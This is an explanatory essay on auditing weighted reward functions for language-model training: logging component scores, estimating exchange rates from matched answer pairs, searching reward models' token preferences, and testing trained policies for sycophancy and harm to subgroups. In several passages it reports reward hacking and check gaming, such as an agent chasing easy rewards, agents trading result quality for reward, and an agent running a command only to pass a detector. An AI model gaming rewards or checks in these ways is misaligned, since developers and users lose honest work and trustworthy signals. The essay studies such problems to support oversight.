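An audit of a combined reward compares the tradeoffs a developer intended with the ones that the reward and the trained policy make in practice. It can follow seven steps:

1. Record every signal, where it comes from, its weight and the reason for that weight.
2. Log each signal's score for every answer, alongside the total.
3. Compute effective weights on the current policy's answers.
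4. Recover exchange rates from pairs of answers that differ in one attribute.
5. Train at several weights and plot the results.
6. Test behavior that no signal measures.
7. Split the results by user group and type of use.

Steps 1 to 3 examine the formula, step 4 examines how the reward ranks responses, and steps 5 to 7 examine the trained policy. A formula with sensible effective weights can still train a policy that flatters people, so the later steps are needed even when the early results are good.

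### Records, logs and effective weights

The record should include anything that can change which answer gets the highest reward, such as thresholds, the scale of each score, the instructions to annotators and any filters on the training data. It should also name the pretrained model behind each reward model, because reward models inherit some preferences from it. It should give the reason for each weight, because the same number can correct for how rare a signal is or reflect a judgment about how important it is. If a developer chose a heart weight of 0.1 because it won a live test, then whatever the test measured was the real target. The record can't show whether the reward works as intended.

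Developers can see which signals the reward came from by logging each one separately. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards for correct answers, for relying on retrieved text, and for keeping searches efficient and varied. The total looked good throughout training, so a developer who logged only the total would have missed that the share of exactly correct answers fell while the agent collected the easier rewards.

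Verma recommends storing the full text of each answer, every component score, flags for truncated or unreadable answers, and the version of the reward code. The developer can then rescore old answers when the reward changes. Complete logs take a lot of space, so a developer might keep them for tests and store only a sample of the logs from training.

Each signal's effective weight, the share of variation in the reward that it accounts for, can be calculated from the same logs. The weights need recalculating as the policy changes. They measure how strongly a signal affects the ranking, but not whether the signal measures anything worthwhile. A heart model, for example, could have a large effective weight just because it scores farewells highly. A low effective weight may mean that the signal never mattered, or that the policy has already learned to score well on it, as with NVIDIA's length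 reward.

### Exchange rates from matched pairs

A developer may know the weight on hearts without knowing how many factual errors a warmer tone can offset, because neither warmth nor accuracy appears in the formula. An auditor can find out by looking at which responses the reward scores higher.

Suppose raters grade the warmth of answers from 1 to 5 and count the factual errors in each one. The auditor collects, say, 3,000 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and checks which one gets the higher reward.

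| How answer A differs from answer B | Pairs | Reward favors A |
|---|---|---|
| One point warmer, same number of errors | 1,000 | 690 |
| Same warmth, one fewer error | 1,000 | 830 |
| One point warmer, one more error | 1,000 | 313 |

A logistic regression then fits the formula

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_w\,\Delta_{\text{warmth}} + \beta_a\,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that the reward favors A, and each $\Delta$ is A's value minus B's. One fewer error counts as one point of accuracy. The first row gives $\beta_w = \log(0.69/0.31) = 0.80$, and the second gives $\beta_a = \log(0.83/0.17) = 1.59$. The third row tests the formula, which predicts log-odds of 0.80 − 1.59 = −0.79, or a 31 percent chance that the reward favors A. That matches the table, so fitting all three rows together gives the same coefficients.

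The ratio of the coefficients is 0.80/1.59, or about 0.5, so one point of warmth offsets half a factual error. An answer that is two points warmer can contain one more error and still win about half the time. A doctor or a teacher could judge whether that tradeoff is acceptable without knowing anything about reward weights.

Only the ratio of the coefficients can be read as an exchange rate, because the size of each coefficient depends on how much the answers differ in other ways. If the pairs in the first row were identical apart from warmth, and the reward always favored warmth, A would win every time and the regression would have no finite solution. The auditor could then regress the difference between the two reward scores instead, or collect more pairs in which warmth and accuracy conflict by different amounts.

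The method also works on a joint model, which has no visible weights, because it needs only pairs of answers and which one the model scores higher. For example, a model trained on overall ratings still scores both a warm answer with an error and a cooler answer without one, so the two scores can be compared.

When each signal has its own model, the method can show that an attribute affects the reward through several signals. Suppose one point of warmth raises the heart score by 0.2 and the helpfulness score by 0.05. With weights of 0.3 on hearts and 0.7 on helpfulness, the reward rises by 0.06 + 0.035 = 0.095. Removing the heart signal would eliminate only about 63% of that increase.

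### Making pairs that match

Natural pairs of answers rarely differ in only one attribute, so auditors can ask a language model to rewrite an answer and change only the attribute being tested. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses such rewrites as approximations, because generating perfect ones is intractable. The model may also fix typos or tidy the formatting.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for a rewriter's unintended changes by rewriting each answer twice. Suppose a cold answer with typos has a reward of 1.0. The rewriter makes it warm but also fixes the typos, and the reward rises to 1.8. The rewriter then makes the answer cold again but leaves the typos fixed, and the reward falls to 1.3. Comparing the original with the first rewrite attributes 0.8 points to warmth, which includes the effect of fixing the typos. Comparing the two rewrites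 attributes only 0.5 to warmth, because neither contains typos.

The correction works if the side effects are the same in both directions of the rewrite and the reward simply adds their effect to that of the target attribute. The first condition fails if the rewriter adds fifty words whenever it makes an answer warmer and cuts fifty whenever it makes one colder. The rewrites would still differ in length, and the effect of that difference would be counted as an effect of warmth.

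*DynaCF* (2026) uses a simpler check. It rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to neutralize features such as formatting, wordiness or tone, then tests whether the reward model now scores the other answer higher. Frequent reversals suggest that the reward model relies on style more than content.

### What can mislead the regression

Correlated attributes are the most common problem. Suppose one point of warmth adds 0.2 to the reward and fifty extra words add 0.6. If each point of warmth comes with fifty extra words on average, a linear regression that leaves out length will estimate warmth's effect as 0.8. Including length solves the problem only if warmth and length sometimes vary separately. If they never do, the auditor needs new response pairs in which they do.

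A measure may also fail to capture the attribute it is named after. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 chatbot responses rated by 1,396 people. Its automatic measure of "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalized words, and was almost unrelated to how factual and informative people found a response. Length predicted those judgments better. Similarly, an auditor who measures warmth by counting exclamation marks may end up with an exchange rate for punctuation rather than for warmth.

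Language models can grade attributes more flexibly, but their grades of factual accuracy are noisy. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes. When two models preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 91.5 percent of the time on which was more harmful, but only 64.2 percent of the time on which was more factually accurate.

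Noise in the measurement of an attribute makes that attribute look less important. If only 60 percent of the variation in the accuracy grades were real, a simple linear regression would shrink the accuracy coefficient by 40 percent. In the earlier example, the coefficient would fall from 1.59 to about 0.95, and one point of warmth would appear to be worth 0.84 errors instead of 0.5. The auditor would conclude that the reward penalized errors less than it did.

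The regression also assumes that the exchange rate is the same everywhere. Llama 2's rule violates this assumption because it rewards each answer for either safety or helpfulness, never both. A regression over all the answers would produce a moderate weight on safety that applied to none of them. Chen and colleagues found that people's preferences vary too. In conversations about controversial topics, length counted for more and refusals counted less against a response. An auditor can fit a separate regression for each type of prompt, then check its predictions on pairs not used to fit it.

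### What feedback datasets and AI judges favor

Before training a joint model, auditors can run the same regression on human choices to see what the model is likely to learn. Earlier audits started from a fixed list of features, so they couldn't reveal a preference that nobody had thought to include. *SEAL* (2024), for example, regressed reward scores on 19 features, two intended and 17 unintended.

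In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found the features automatically. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder broke these differences into 32 recurring features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a logistic regression estimated each feature's effect on people's choices, holding answer length constant.

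Across seven datasets, these features captured an average of 67 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They also revealed conflicts between the datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 14 points.

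The team then reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs that the audit had identified as showing the preference against refusals most strongly. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2 percent on the safety section of RewardBench 2, compared with 8.9 percent without the correction and 25 percent for guessing. Its other scores didn't get noticeably worse.

An auditor should read the underlying answers, as a result from the Community Alignment dataset shows. Emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. The answers suggested that the rate fell because sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A reward model might still learn to give sustainability low scores on questions where it matters.

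No method can recover a preference that the data never tests. If both answers in every pair are equally warm, people's choices don't show how much they value warmth. Asking a language model to explain the choices doesn't solve this. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for 18,319 Chatbot Arena choices, but those reasons are guesses, and even a plausible one may not be why the person voted that way.

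Developers also use AI judges' verdicts as rewards, and auditors can estimate the judges' priorities in the same way. Cao and colleagues used each judge's overall choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The judges' weights differed even when the team used the same attribute comparisons for all of them, so their disagreement came partly from different priorities and not only from different assessments of each attribute.

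### A search over every one-word answer

An auditor can also look for preferences without choosing attributes in advance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments a language model works with, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and ranked highly on RewardBench.

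All the rankings were positively correlated, but even models from the same developer differed considerably. Common words tended to get higher scores, and in half the models this held after the team adjusted for how positive the words were. For the question about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, as they should, but the ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the first one. Some evasive answers, such as "depends," scored well on both questions.

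To compare the reward models with people, the team used about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two items (things, people or concepts) they rank higher. The average Kendall's τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, meaning they ordered about 65 percent of pairs the same way. Two reward models agreed on about 78 percent of pairs. Agreement with people was weaker among the 100 lowest-ranked items than among the top 100, which is a concern if a reward has to distinguish bad answers from terrible ones.

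Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320. The most troubling gap was for "Black people," which people ranked at about 203 and the models at 6,591 on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may teach reward models to penalize words that often appear in offensive text, and so to devalue the groups themselves, but they didn't test this.

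The search is exhaustive only for very short answers. A model that gives a group's name a low score as "the greatest thing ever" may still score a medical answer for a member of that group fairly, so an auditor would need matched pairs to find out. A separate search for high- and low-scoring phrases found similar patterns but couldn't cover every phrase. The website's users were volunteers who saw pictures with the items, so their ranking isn't a reliable standard for what people in general value.

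### Values inherited from the pretrained model

The same method revealed that a reward model's scores also depend on its base model, an influence that no weight in the formula controls. Of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love," and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom."

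Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was a general pattern. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad. They compared how the models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills," and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends," using word lists from psychology. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For negative questions, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of about 0.4).

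The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before any instruction training. To separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the feedback, the team trained new reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stabilized without closing. More data helped, and the team estimates that reducing the difference takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. But in reward models built on Qwen, the gap remained after 100,000.

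These results also come from one-word answers, and the training experiments used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how much of the difference would appear in a chatbot's full responses. Still, they are a reason to retest each reward model if a developer changes its starting model, even if the feedback data and weights stay the same. Adding more signals may also leave the bias in place if all the per-signal models start from the same pretrained model.

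### Reweighting logged answers

A developer who has logged the component scores can try new weights with almost no extra computation. The developer recalculates each answer's total, checks which answers would now win, and reads the ones whose rank changed. For best-of-n selection, this shows the exact effect on the logged candidates, because new weights don't change the model that writes them.

Training differs from reweighting a log because it changes which answers the policy writes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 opens by saying goodbye to the user. A log of 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, in which case no choice of weights can rank one first. But if the new reward scores these answers $8\beta$ higher than the rest, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, their odds under the optimal policy rise by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, and their share of the policy's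 answers rises from 0.01 percent to 23 percent.

In *GRACE-DS*, Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) both reweighted logged runs and ran new ones, using AI agents that build prediction models from tables of data. Their reward gave 55 percent of the weight to predictive performance, 30 percent to code quality and 15 percent to planning. Across 3,360 logged runs, the correlation between the reward earned before the final submission and the quality of the result was 0.18 with the original weights and 0.13 when the weights on performance and code quality were swapped.

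They also reran the agents under 15 sets of weights. The average quality of the results was 0.521 with the original weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the others, and no difference from the original was statistically clear. This suggests the weights made little difference in this setting. But the agents were already trained and were responding to feedback during a task, so even the new runs don't show what a policy would learn from months of training on the new weights.

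### Training at several weights

The most direct test is to train a policy at each of several weights and plot one outcome against another. The slope between neighboring points is the exchange rate that training produced. In Meta's heart experiment, for example, helpfulness fell by about 0.07 points for each ten-point gain in hearts between the two lowest weights, and by about 0.10 between the two highest.

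Such plots can be misleading if each point comes from one training run, because runs with identical settings also differ. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two weights, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs at each weight, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The constant gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Verma, whose runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, calculates that a 5-point difference would take 16 runs per weight and a 2-point difference about 99. Larger models may vary less. But even with a standard deviation of only 1 point, confirming a 1.4-point rise in safety violations, like the one Meta reported, would take eight runs at each weight. Few developers could afford that, so they should at least repeat one setting to see how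 much the results vary.

An auditor can also use training to test whether they have understood a reward model. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, wrote simple formulas to imitate a large reward model, trained policies on the formulas, and checked whether the large model's scores for those policies rose too. When the formula rewarded only length, those scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. Formulas that also penalized repetition and rewarded relevance did much better. A regression might correctly show that a reward model favors longer answers, but it wouldn't show how long that preference lasts once a policy starts optimizing for length.

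### Behavior and users that the scores miss

The plot can only include measured outcomes, and OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update. One way to test for it is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who confidently states a wrong answer, and count how often the chatbot switches to the user's answer. For the medication example, the test could vary how pleased the user sounds about stopping and check whether the warning disappears.

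Tests like these find only the problems that someone suspects. To look for others, auditors can read the answers whose rewards rose most during training, or use an automatic method like the one from Movva and colleagues to find how answers from the new policy differ from those of the old one. Either approach could have flagged the repeated farewells from Meta's chatbot, even if no one had thought to count the word "bye."

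Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. If a new weight raises answer quality by 3 points in the 80 percent of conversations that are casual and lowers it by 7 points in the 20 percent about health, the overall average still rises by 1 point. Different groups can want opposite things. In Community Alignment, people generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs.

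Groups need to be large enough to give reliable estimates. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much individuals valued length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure their preferences well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. Written feedback was a useful clue, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. A developer who compares 20 groups at the 5 percent significance level should also expect about one to appear different by chance.

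### Who should audit, and what they need to see

The developer has to do much of the audit, because it holds the logs and can train new policies. But the team that chose the weights shouldn't be the only one to judge them, especially if the company measures that team's success by engagement. Auditors also need some power over releases, because raising concerns may not be enough. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

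Besides a list of weights like the one X published, an outside auditor of a chatbot would need the scale of each score, the component scores for a sample of recent answers, and a way to submit answers and see their rewards. Submitting answers and seeing their rewards is enough to recover exchange rates, even if the company keeps its formula secret. Since logs contain private conversations, the auditor could use specially written prompts or work on the company's own systems.

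Outsiders have rarely had such access. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major lab had openly released a reward model. The ten they searched came from smaller developers, so the results may not apply to the reward models used to train popular chatbots. Outsiders can still test the finished chatbot for flattery or unfair treatment, but they can't tell whether the reward caused what they find.

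### Whether disclosure helps people game the reward

The main objection to disclosing the reward formula is that people will exploit it. This is a serious concern for a social media feed, where people adapt their posts to the weights. But a chatbot's policy learns what earns reward by trial and error, whether or not anyone publishes the formula. Disclosure could help outsiders who influence the signals, such as a group that coordinates its thumbs ratings, or outsiders who want to find harmful answers that the reward favors.

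The risk depends on what the developer discloses. An attacker gains little from knowing that safety has a weight of 0.3, but one with a copy of the reward model could search for text that scores well for the wrong reasons, as researchers did with the open models. Disclosing exact detection rules is also risky. Tsymbalov and colleagues hide theirs because an agent that knew them could, for example, run the command that counts missing values just to pass the check, then ignore those values.

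Their experiments include a limited test of disclosure, in which some agents were told to maximize the reward and one group of these was also given the names of the public criteria. Agents doing the task normally scored 0.754 on quality. Compared with them, the agents without the names raised their reward by 0.003 and lowered quality by 0.050, while the agents with the names raised their reward by 0.014 and lowered quality by 0.039. Disclosing the names didn't make the loss in quality larger. But the agents never saw the detection rules, and they had only one task in which to exploit the criteria, whereas a policy in training gets millions of attempts.

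A reasonable compromise is to publish the signals, weights, exchange rates and test results, and to share the reward model and detection rules only with auditors who agree to keep them confidential. Developers should also keep some test prompts private, because published prompts can end up in training data. A chatbot trained on them could pass the sycophancy test but still flatter people who phrase their questions differently.
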